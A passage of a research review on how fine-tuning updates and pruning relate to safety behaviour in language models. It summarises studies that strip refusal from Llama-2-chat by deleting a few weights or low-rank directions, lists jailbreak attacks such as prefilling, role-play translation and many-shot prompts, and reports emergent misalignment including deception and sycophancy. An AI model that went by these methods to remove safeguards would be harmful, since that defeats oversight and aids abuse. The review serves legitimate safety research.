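The preference experiment is a more direct test. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The model trained on unswapped pairs preferred the better answer in 65% of about 190 new pairs (74% with a second seed), while the model trained on the partly swapped data was at chance, with 51%. Yet their updates had the same size and nearly the same shape. Their main directions were also about as similar as those of two unswapped runs with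 different seeds. The top 16 output directions had an overlap of 0.27 in the first comparison and 0.28 in the second, where identical directions would give 1 and chance gives about 0.04.

So most of what makes a preference update recognisable appears to come from the training process and the text, and very little from the preference. The control isn't perfect, since half its pairs were the same as in the real run, and the experiment used one small model that learned the preference only modestly. Still, an auditor couldn't conclude from an update's concentration that the model had learned a preference, or that the data had taught it anything coherent. For reasons Altaf could not explain, the most concentrated updates came from training on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, which put 9% of the energy into one direction in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2.

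What an update does depends on its directions as well as their strengths. Altaf added random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, each matched in size to the real update, which is the difference between the base and instruct models. The random updates cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the real update raises it to 64.5%. One of the random updates had exactly the same singular values as the real one and differed only in its directions.

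Ranking an update's directions by strength didn't separate useful changes from useless ones in two tests, neither of which measured a safety behaviour. A method called Timber shrinks the weakest directions, roughly on the reasoning that they hold noise while the strong ones hold what the model learned. In Qwen3-0.6B, its cut-off affects only the last 1.1% of the update's energy, and Altaf found that even deleting that part had no measurable effect on GSM8K. Halving a much larger group of weak directions, set by a lower cut-off based on stable rank, raised accuracy by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Shrinking the whole update evenly to the same size, by multiplying it by about 0.75, raised accuracy by 3.4 points. On a harder science test, both of these larger edits seemed to lower accuracy.

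### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Dividing an update by entry looks more promising after reinforcement learning, which leaves most entries of ΔW at zero. Mukherjee and colleagues call the changed weights a subnetwork and tested whether training it alone could reproduce the result of full training. After a full run, they went back to the starting model and trained it again with the same data and settings, freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The second model matched the first in 94.0% of its weights with DPO and in 90.5% with PRIME, which also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. The retrained models scored slightly higher on tests than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 instead of 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 instead of 69.8 for PRIME.

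This shows that the other weights didn't need to change. It doesn't yet localise any behaviour, because the subnetwork contains everything the training changed. Resetting the whole subnetwork to its old values would restore the original model, so the subnetwork passes the test of necessity by definition. It also extends over nearly every matrix, so it doesn't single out a region of the model.

The updates' sparsity is compatible with their nearly full rank, 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has 1% of its entries filled and a rank of 100. But this rank is another count of directions, so it has the weakness described above. For the preference and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2, Altaf found threshold counts above 90%, but only 13% and 3% of the directions, respectively, were stronger than rounding the stored weights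 could have produced. Much of the apparent rank may therefore come from rounding, though this may not be true of the models Mukherjee and colleagues measured, which were different.

The number of changed weights depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this tolerance hides real changes in small weights. They counted every change in the stored value and found that 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained on maths, were unchanged. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed tolerance to the same model and found that 77.4% were unchanged. The update is sparse either way, but the stricter count makes the subnetwork of changed weights about twice as large.

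### Why most of the stored weights stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the data, because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers and training on them should change it little. They found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. The usual restraints on reinforcement learning made little difference. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

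Another explanation is rounding. Language models usually compute with weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Larger weights therefore have larger gaps between the values they can take. As Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain, a training step smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight usually disappears when the weight is rounded. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is

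0.02/256 ≈ 0.00008

For a weight of 0.02, half the gap between neighbouring rounded values is about 0.00006, and a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The weight would therefore need 20 or more steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. The steps are this small because Adam, the standard optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's usual size, so the step is close to the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small.

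Most training software keeps a second copy of the weights in fp32, a more precise 32-bit format, and adds each step to that copy. It then rounds the result to bf16 for the next computation. These small steps accumulate in the fp32 copy until the rounded value changes. Software that stores only bf16 weights loses each small step.

The measurements fit this explanation well. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, while about 99% of the rounded weights didn't change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same contrast in a 30-billion-parameter model, where less than 1% of the bf16 weights changed between synchronisations although nearly all of the fp32 weights did. With fp16, a 16-bit format with smaller gaps between representable values, 2.4% changed. For DPO, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate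 Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training directly in bf16 needs larger learning rates to make up for the updates lost to rounding.

Rounding can also make an update sparse without reinforcement learning from a model's own answers. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. When he switched to fp32, at most 0.001% stayed the same, including in the DPO runs.

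The 99% figure is for single steps, so it doesn't by itself explain why so many weights are unchanged after a whole run. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps. If every step moved a weight the same way, the total would be 0.0012, about 15 times the threshold for a weight of 0.02. If the direction of each step were random, the typical distance would be √400 × 0.000003, or 0.00006, close to the threshold, so only some weights would change. This rough calculation suggests that the steps largely cancel, and the training data could well affect how much. The data and the rounding may both be needed to explain the result. Reinforcement learning also tends to use lower learning rates than supervised training, which would account for part of the contrast between the two.

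Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes updates look sparser, but say it isn't the underlying cause. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, mostly to maths and coding problems. In their account, pretraining leaves each weight matrix with a few strong singular directions, and changes along these would disrupt the model most. Reinforcement learning, which takes small steps, tends to avoid these directions, while supervised training doesn't. To test this, they rebuilt each matrix from its strongest directions and labelled the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix "principal". Reinforcement learning changed these entries less often than chance would predict.

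Zhu and colleagues also compared five fine-tuning runs that started from the same base model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, the sets of changed entries had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of entries changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either), against 0.43 expected by chance. The changes formed bands along particular rows and columns. When the researchers rotated or reordered parts of a layer without changing the model's function, the overlap between a run from the altered model and an ordinary run fell to chance in that layer and stayed high elsewhere.

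These findings show that the location of the changes depends on the starting weights, but rounding could still be the reason. Small weights change most easily under rounding, and runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so their changes should overlap more than chance even if training has no preference for any direction. Principal entries tend to be large, so rounding would hide more of the changes there. The rotation also alters which entries are small. Rounding could also explain why Zhu and colleagues got the worst result when they trained only the principal half of the weights, since large weights would be harder to train under rounding. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the full run. Comparing changes in the fp32 copy among weights of equal size would better separate the two explanations.

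For safety research, the cause of the sparsity matters more than the sparsity itself. A model released in bf16 computes only with its rounded weights, so the changed entries are its whole update. But if rounding selected those entries largely by size, a small subnetwork is no evidence that the new behaviour needs only a few weights. The rotation result is another reason not to treat single entries as the natural units of an update, because rewriting a layer without changing its function alters which entries training changes.

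### Two updates for one behaviour

Models can learn the same skill through very different updates, so an auditor may not be able to recognise a behaviour by a characteristic update. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned maths by reinforcement learning from the same base model. In nearly every layer, the two updates in each pair were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. They conclude that separate runs reach the same skill by different shortcuts.

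The strength of this result is hard to judge because they don't compare it with chance. Two random matrices with a million entries each typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.001, so a value of 0.03 would look like zero on a graph and still be far above chance. Their other figures help a little. In their pair of 7-billion-parameter maths models, both runs changed the same 11.5% of the weights and moved about half of those (5.6% of all weights) in opposite directions, as we would expect if the two updates were unrelated.

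Another pair of updates shows much more agreement. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained from a common base, again, one on maths and the other on coding. Both runs changed the same 18.5% of the weights, but only 1.9% of all weights moved in opposite directions, so about nine in ten of the shared changes were in the same direction. Updates like these are unlikely to be orthogonal. These two updates for different skills have more in common than the two for the same skill, perhaps because the training recipes were more alike.

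Orthogonal updates can also share an output direction. Suppose one update is uv₁ᵀ and another is uv₂ᵀ, with v₁ perpendicular to v₂. Their cosine similarity is zero, yet both add a multiple of the same vector u to the output, in response to different inputs. Altaf measured this kind of overlap between two DPO runs, comparing only their output directions, and found a value of 0.28. So perhaps only part of an update, such as the directions it adds to the residual stream, recurs from run to run. Researchers who build a subspace from several safety updates are looking for such a shared part.

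Updates that teach the same skill can also differ in rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and others that LoRA adapters, even of rank one, can match the performance of full reinforcement learning, although full training usually gives an update of nearly full rank. Since different updates can produce the same behaviour for these skills, an auditor who knows one update that produces a behaviour can't assume that the next model with that behaviour will have a similar update.

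Two updates for the same skill may also fail to work together. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of their two 7-billion-parameter maths models, both trained with reinforcement learning. The merged model scored 63.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the separate models had scored 72.5% and 80.1%, and the base model 71.5%. Averaging two supervised models from the same base gave 71.9%, slightly above the better of the two. The supervised models came from different developers and had weaker scores before merging, so reinforcement learning may not be the only reason for the difference.

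## Do harmful answers and refusals depend on a small set of weights?

A finished model doesn't necessarily rely on the weights that training changed. Researchers can find the weights it does rely on by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero, and seeing which behaviours disappear. Engineers originally used pruning to make networks smaller. Safety researchers have used it to study both how models refuse harmful requests and how they write harmful answers once something bypasses the refusal.

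### Choosing what to remove

A model has too many weights to delete and test one by one, so researchers estimate the effect of each deletion. They start with prompts paired with responses that show the behaviour, and compute the loss L = −log p(response | prompt), which is low when the model considers the response likely. Setting a weight Wᵢⱼ to zero changes it by −Wᵢⱼ. For a small change, the loss moves by roughly the size of the change times the gradient:

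L(with Wᵢⱼ = 0) − L ≈ −Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ

The importance score is the product Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ, averaged over the examples. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 scores −0.01, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the response less likely. A negative score therefore marks a weight that supports the response, and a positive score marks one that works against it. Taking the absolute value gives both kinds a high score, which helps when looking for every weight with a large influence. Unlike a weight's size, the score stays the same when a ReLU neuron is rescaled, because a rescaling that doubles one of the neuron's weights also halves that weight's gradient.

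However, the estimate assumes small changes to one weight at a time. In the toy refusal network from the first section, a small change to either weight leaves the refusal score at its ceiling, so both gradients are zero. The estimate is therefore zero for both weights, even though refusal depends on the pair. These estimates only identify candidate weights, and testing the pruned model provides the evidence.

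Many of the weights that matter for a refusal also matter for writing any sentence at all. Researchers therefore score the weights again on ordinary tasks and subtract:

S = S_target(q) − S_ordinary(p)

Here S_target(q) is the top fraction q of weights for the behaviour under study, and S_ordinary(p) is the top fraction p for ordinary tasks. The researchers set the weights in S to zero and measure the effect on both the behaviour and the ordinary tasks. Subtracting S_ordinary(p) should limit the damage pruning does elsewhere, but whether the weights left in S matter much for the behaviour still has to be tested.

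### Removing refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied this procedure to refusal in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat models. They used absolute scores, and their "neurons" are single weights. After they deleted less than 3% of the weights in the smaller model, it refused almost no harmful instructions. Its average accuracy on six standard language tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.50.

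Random guessing would score about 0.375 on those tests, so a model at 0.50 has lost more than a third of its margin over chance. The researchers also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so a muddled answer would count. But the subtraction clearly helped, because when they deleted the top-scoring safety weights without it, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing.

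They got a cleaner result by removing directions instead of single weights. They recorded the outputs of each matrix W while the model processed refusals, and used singular value decomposition to find the main output directions. They did the same for ordinary answers. If Πₛ projects onto the main directions for refusals and Πᵤ onto those for ordinary answers, the part to remove is

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW

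Each edit subtracts (I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW from a weight matrix W. ΠₛW is the part of W whose output lies along the refusal directions, and multiplying by I − Πᵤ removes anything along the ordinary directions from that part. Subtracting fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, was enough to undo most refusals. After one such edit, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful instructions in normal use, and its accuracy was still 0.58. Later work gave less support to the idea that safety has a subspace of its own.

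Wei and colleagues also compared the top 5% of weights for refusals with the top 5% for ordinary answers in each matrix. The two sets overlapped less in MLP matrices than in attention matrices. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), experiments that copied weights from aligned models into unaligned ones also pointed to MLPs, particularly those in the middle of the network. A component can carry information about harm without refusal depending on it. For more than half the attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, a simple classifier using only that head's activations could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the most informative heads weakened refusal less than deleting the selected weights did, when both reduced the model's accuracy by the same amount.

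Removing parts of a model can reduce refusals even when those parts weren't chosen for their role in safety, so tests of proposed safety weights need a control with random deletions. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing layers from small models, without targeting safety, cut their refusal of unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that deleting 30 components that looked critical for safety had almost the same effect as deleting random components, with refusal rates of 32.5% and 32.6%. Compression had already removed half the model's weights, so the same components may matter more in an intact model.

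### Is there only one such set?

If refusal had a fixed location, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten datasets and several models. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one. For the score described above, the overlap was 0.28–0.46, and it fell to 0.15–0.26 after they subtracted the weights that matter for ordinary tasks. A related score, which multiplies each weight's size by the size of its inputs, gave 0.55–0.72 before subtraction and 0.25–0.37 after.

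Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict, because it counts a weight as shared only if it appears in all ten selections. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common, so the methods do pick some of the same weights repeatedly. The study also didn't establish whether the different selections have the same effects. Still, the overlap depended on the data. With the gradient-based scores, harm categories closer in meaning tended to give more similar selections.

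Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *SafeEvo* that several sets can serve the same function. They studied three base models, which have had no alignment training but still refuse some harmful requests. They trained an on-off switch for every row of the MLP matrices, rather than scoring weights, and kept the weights fixed. They used this training to look for a small group of rows that produces refusals when the other rows are off, and without which the model complies.

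The selected group of weights made up less than 1% of each model's parameters. The base models refused 16–48% of the harmful requests in a new test set. They refused 100% when only the selected rows were switched on in the MLPs, and none when only the other rows were on. Deleting the selected group changed how often the models complied much more than deleting random groups of the same size.

Yu and colleagues therefore claim that the selected rows are sufficient as well as necessary, but the sufficiency result needs some qualification. They applied the switches only to the MLPs, so all the attention layers were still available. Choosing which rows to keep is also a kind of training, and may create refusal behaviour from parts that previously served other functions. A network that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100%.

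When they repeated the search on a partly aligned version of one model, the groups of rows overlapped by only 26% on average, though each group could produce refusals by itself. They interpret this as redundancy. But in the base models, deleting a single group abolished refusal, which would not happen if the groups were independent backups like the two weights in the toy network. Perhaps every group depends on the rows the groups share, but this is only a guess because the two results come from different stages of training.

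### Removing harmful answers

A model that fails to refuse still has to write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked whether that ability also depends on a few weights. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), has four steps:

1. Collect harmful answers from a version of the model with its refusals disabled.
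2. Give each weight a signed score on these answers, and keep the weights that most strongly support them.
3. Subtract the weights with the highest absolute scores on ordinary instructions and answers.
4. Set the rest to zero in the original model and test it.

The sign matters in the second step because a weight that suppresses harmful answers also has a large absolute score, and deleting it would make the model more harmful. The third step is meant to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary answers, whatever the sign of that influence.

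The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and whether it gave specific, relevant information. An answer that contains no refusal phrase but also no useful information gets a low score, so StrongREJECT is a better measure than the one Wei and colleagues used. The test requests covered malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content, and came from a different dataset than the one used to find the weights.

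These models normally refuse such requests, so Orgad and colleagues tested them under eight kinds of attack. Deleting about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made the answers much less harmful. The table gives average scores before and after pruning for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
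| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompt with 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

The size of the effect varies a lot. With 16 examples of compliance in the prompt instead of 256, the pruned Llama model was slightly more harmful than the original (0.245 against 0.218). The hardest test disabled refusal and also started the model's answer with a few compliant words (prefilling). In that test, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, while the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. On requests from the dataset used to find the weights, pruning reduced harmfulness under the same combination of attacks by 82–95% and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, by no more than 5 points. Those figures are optimistic because they take the best result from many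 pruning settings, and the selected weights probably fit that dataset better than new requests.

Pruning left ordinary abilities mostly intact. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the smaller Qwen model, while instruction following declined more. Pruned models often went back to refusing, even after starting an answer with compliant words. When refusal was also disabled, they often produced incoherent text or repeated a single character.

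As a control, Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matched to the original selection in size and in number per matrix. This changed neither harmfulness nor ordinary performance, so the original effect doesn't come from deleting that many weights of that size. In another control, they kept the selected weights and deleted the next highest-scoring ones. Harmfulness fell, but by less than when they deleted the selected weights, and the gap was wider under stronger attacks and in the larger models. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that matter and weights that don't.

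The third control applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, using the models' answers to 1,000 quiz questions. In all three models, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. B-TAP evidently can't isolate every ability. But factual recall is extremely broad, and a narrower harmless skill, such as giving chess advice, would be a fairer comparison. The researchers don't claim that harmfulness is uniquely separable. The finding also doesn't seem to depend on gradient scores, since Si, Li and colleagues (2026) report using a gradient-free method to remove parameters tied to unsafe behaviour while preserving utility.

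### Shared between kinds of harm, spread over layers

Orgad and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights. They selected weights using one category of harm, deleted them, and tested the model on another category. They left out examples that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when the two were malware and privacy violations. Deleting the weights selected using malware substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pairing also reduced harmful answers in the tested category. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped much more with one another than with those selected for quiz questions.

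So the categories share something, but not necessarily a representation of harm. The developers also trained the model to refuse all of these topics, so the shared weights might, for example, help it continue an answer that its training discourages. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, claimed that the concentration of harmful abilities in few weights explains emergent misalignment. The later version drops this explanation and reports that deleting these weights only occasionally reduces emergent misalignment.

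The selected weights are few but spread across layers. The researchers looked for a run of consecutive layers where deleting the selected weights would work as well as deleting them in every layer. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough in each model. For harmful answers, Llama needed half its layers, and in the Qwen models no run of half the layers was enough. Refusal thus resembles a gate at one stage of the computation, while the ability to write harmful answers depends on weights throughout much of the network.

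### Separation grows during training

Orgad and colleagues call a behaviour separable if pruning can reduce it sharply with little loss of other abilities. To compare models, they tried many pruning settings and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness for a given loss of TriviaQA accuracy. With prefilled answers and a permitted loss of 5 points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in its base model.

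OLMo-3-7B is especially useful here because its developers released a version from each stage of training. The next table uses the same 5-point limit.

| Training completed | Reduction, prefilled answers | Refusal rate before → after pruning | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | 33% → 8% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | 45% → 13% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | 50% → 58% | not tested |
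| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 46% → 96% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 79% → 99% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 87% → 99% | 72.8% |

Much of the fairly steady rise in the prefilling column reflects refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the pruned model refused or added warnings in 96% of its answers, and the reduction from pruning was less than half as large with refusal disabled. Most of the reduction remained without refusal only from preference training onwards. With a permitted loss of 10 points, the figures in the last column become 38.5%, 94.1% and 95.6%. This column allows the fairest comparison between stages because the three unpruned models were about equally harmful with refusal disabled, with scores of 0.60 to 0.64.

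The researchers propose that training first installs a refusal gate, and further alignment training then concentrates the weights critical for harmful answers into a small, separable set. Other models fit this account reasonably well. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, pruning reduced harmfulness by 65.5% with prefilled answers and only 12.2% with refusal disabled. Pruning reduced harmfulness by over 93% in the Qwen base models, which seems not to fit the account, but these models already refused or gave warnings in 40–48% of cases, and their pretraining data may have included refusals.

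This evidence comes from comparing finished models rather than from a controlled experiment. In OLMo-3, preference training came after supervised fine-tuning and used different data, so either the method or the extra training could have caused the jump. The base models also couldn't reliably follow harmful instructions, so the researchers had to start the models' answers with words from an instruct model, which may have made it harder to find the right weights. The results also varied with model size. In Qwen2.5, there was no useful separation at 1.5 billion parameters, and the separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

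### What survives the deletion

Orgad and colleagues claim only that the selected weights are necessary for harmful answers. The weights aren't sufficient, because a model that loses all its other weights can't produce language. The small number of selected weights also doesn't show that the ability is stored in them. Orgad and colleagues cite work on "super weights", single parameters whose deletion can ruin a language model even though they don't contain its knowledge of English. Excluding the weights needed for ordinary tasks from the selection makes this kind of general damage less likely, but the selected weights may still be only a small part of a much larger mechanism that fails without them.

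The pruning isn't fully specific to harmful answers either. The researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading. The original Llama model refused 2.3% of them and the pruned one refused 70.1%. The pruned Qwen models rarely refused, but the smaller one apologised before answering 73.0% of the time and the larger one 45.9%. Neither did this before pruning. Standard benchmarks contain few such questions, so they make the pruning look more precise than it is. This caution doesn't explain all of the fall in harmful answers, because harmfulness also fell with refusal disabled. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

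It is similarly hard to say which weights refusal needs. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in two ways, one of which deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. In Llama, the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by 0.02%, which they describe as near zero. They use the Jaccard index elsewhere, which divides the number of shared weights by the number of weights in either set. If the 0.02% is also a Jaccard index, it could not have exceeded about 0.04% for sets of such unequal size. In that case, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. The overlap may therefore be much greater than the percentage suggests.

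Fine-tuning gives the clearest indication of what the pruning left in place. After training on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models regained much of their ability to write harmful answers. Thirty examples can't teach a model the details of malware, poisons and fraud, so the remaining weights must have kept most of that knowledge. The recovery was incomplete. A judge model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, and the unpruned models had a median of 9 out of 10 after the same fine-tuning. More of the pruned models' answers got low ratings, often because they had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful answer but no usable content. StrongREJECT gave some of these almost the same score as answers with usable content, so it probably overstates how much of the ability came back.

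## Which safety behaviours come apart, and which move together?

Pruning can show which weights a benchmark score depends on, but not whether the score measures a single behaviour. Researchers design benchmarks around what they want to know about a model, which may not match how the model's mechanisms are divided. A benchmark may combine two abilities that depend on different weights, and one mechanism may affect scores on several benchmarks.

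### A score can combine several behaviours

A model's refusal rate can be a misleading guide to how harmful its answers are. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights that two models use to explain why a request is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then refused 23% of harmful requests instead of 85%, but its StrongREJECT harmfulness score was only 0.03 out of 1, probably because most of its text was incoherent. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same procedure left the refusal rate at 98%, but harmfulness rose from 0.17 to 0.51 when the researchers started the answers with compliant words.

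Other measures of harm can be misleading too. When Orgad and colleagues filled prompts with hundreds of harmful exchanges, the harmful-content classifier Llama-Guard-3 couldn't distinguish a new harmful answer from text the model had copied from the prompt.

Misalignment as scored by a judge model covers an even wider range of behaviour. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces a commonly used judge prompt, in which the lowest score means "completely misaligned with human values (harmful, dangerous, unethical)". A sexist remark, a tip for a robbery and a dangerous dose of a drug all lower the same score. The usual test questions also include "How do I make a quick buck?", and a model trained on risky financial advice may answer with the same kind of advice. Orgad and colleagues therefore count an answer as emergent misalignment only if a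 classifier also places it outside the training domain.

Small changes to an experiment's set-up can alter the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length between the datasets. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that the misalignment rate depends on the response format, and that changing the judge or the scoring threshold substantially changes the rate for the same answers.

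Domingues and colleagues replaced the single rate with separate rates for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and excluded test items from each model's training domain. Since some behaviours were already common before fine-tuning, they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

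Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 60% to 77% gives 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Mean of the behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
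| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | 0.223 | 0.172 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.116 | 0.083 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.032 | +0.9 |

The three Gemma models became more misaligned while refusing slightly more often. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar means, but only the Qwen model became noticeably more sycophantic.

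The researchers also gave all 104 models the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. The resulting rate tracked the mean of the eight behaviours well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it left 40.5% of the variation in individual behaviours unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of models with matching rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, even though discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18.

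These figures are somewhat uncertain because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one random seed and used LLM judges to score the answers. Models gave deceptive answers in 46–70% of cases even before fine-tuning, so a large Δ for deception can reflect a moderate rise. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so part of its high score may reflect lost capability rather than misalignment. But the mismatch between one rate and eight behaviours is much larger than the noise from the choice of test items. That noise would typically produce a largest difference of 0.07 within a pair, and they observed 0.28.

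### Writing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm

Orgad and colleagues used pruning to test whether four abilities that involve harm come apart inside a model. They took the same harmful requests and varied what they asked the model to do:

- **Generation:** they gave the request as it was and scored the answer with StrongREJECT.
- **Refusal:** they gave the request as it was and counted answers with refusal phrases.
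- **Explanation:** they asked the model to analyse why the request is harmful, and a judge model rated the analysis from 1 to 5.
- **Detection:** they asked whether the request is harmful, yes or no, and included harmless requests for comparison.

For each ability, they used B-TAP, the pruning method described in the previous section, to find the weights that matter for it. They then deleted those weights and measured all four abilities. For refusal, they selected the weights that most strongly suppress harmful answers.

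Models without their generation weights often refused even to explain or detect harm. Llama refused every request for an explanation, up from half with those weights intact. To test whether the models could still do these tasks, the researchers began the answers with a few suitable words. Asterisks mark the results obtained this way.

| Model and weights deleted | Harmfulness | Refusal rate | Explanation | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful |
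|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 0.55* | 85% | 4.6* | 99%* | 2%* |
| Llama 8B, generation | 0.04* | 99% | 4.2* | 100%* | 32%* |
| Llama 8B, refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 3.0 | 99% | 39% |
| Qwen 14B, none | 0.17* | 100% | 5.0* | 99%* | 0%* |
| Qwen 14B, generation | 0.00* | 100% | 3.9* | 90%* | 8%* |
| Qwen 14B, refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 3.7 | 63% | 0% |

Deleting the generation weights nearly eliminated harmful answers but left refusal in place, while deleting the refusal weights did the reverse. This pattern, which neurologists call a double dissociation, is stronger evidence that the two abilities are separate than a single dissociation, where the ability that failed might just be the more fragile one. However, a model that refuses everything would write no harmful answers even if it still could. The prefilled answers address this problem, since harmfulness stayed low even when the models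 had already begun to comply.

The other abilities separate less completely. Without its generation weights, Llama kept only part of its ability to detect harm, calling 32% of harmless requests harmful. Deleting the refusal weights made both models' explanations worse. An older method, which deletes far more weights to remove refusal, left Qwen giving explanations that missed the harm. Asked why a request to pirate software is harmful, it fluently discussed the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software", and it objected to building a network of hijacked computers because of the cost.

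In Llama, no amount of pruning removed harm detection without also damaging factual recall and coherence. In Qwen, the researchers found weights whose deletion appeared to remove detection while leaving most other abilities intact, and they conclude that detection is separable in that model. But the pruned model answered "no" to harmful and harmless requests alike, and its average score on a set of language tests fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The deletion may have impaired its ability to say "yes" rather than its ability to recognise harm.

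The weights selected for different abilities hardly overlapped. For every pair of abilities, less than 3.3% of the distinct weights across the two sets were in both. If the sets are equal in size, each shares less than about 6.4% of its weights with the other. Even a 1% overlap, though, would be far above chance for sets this small.

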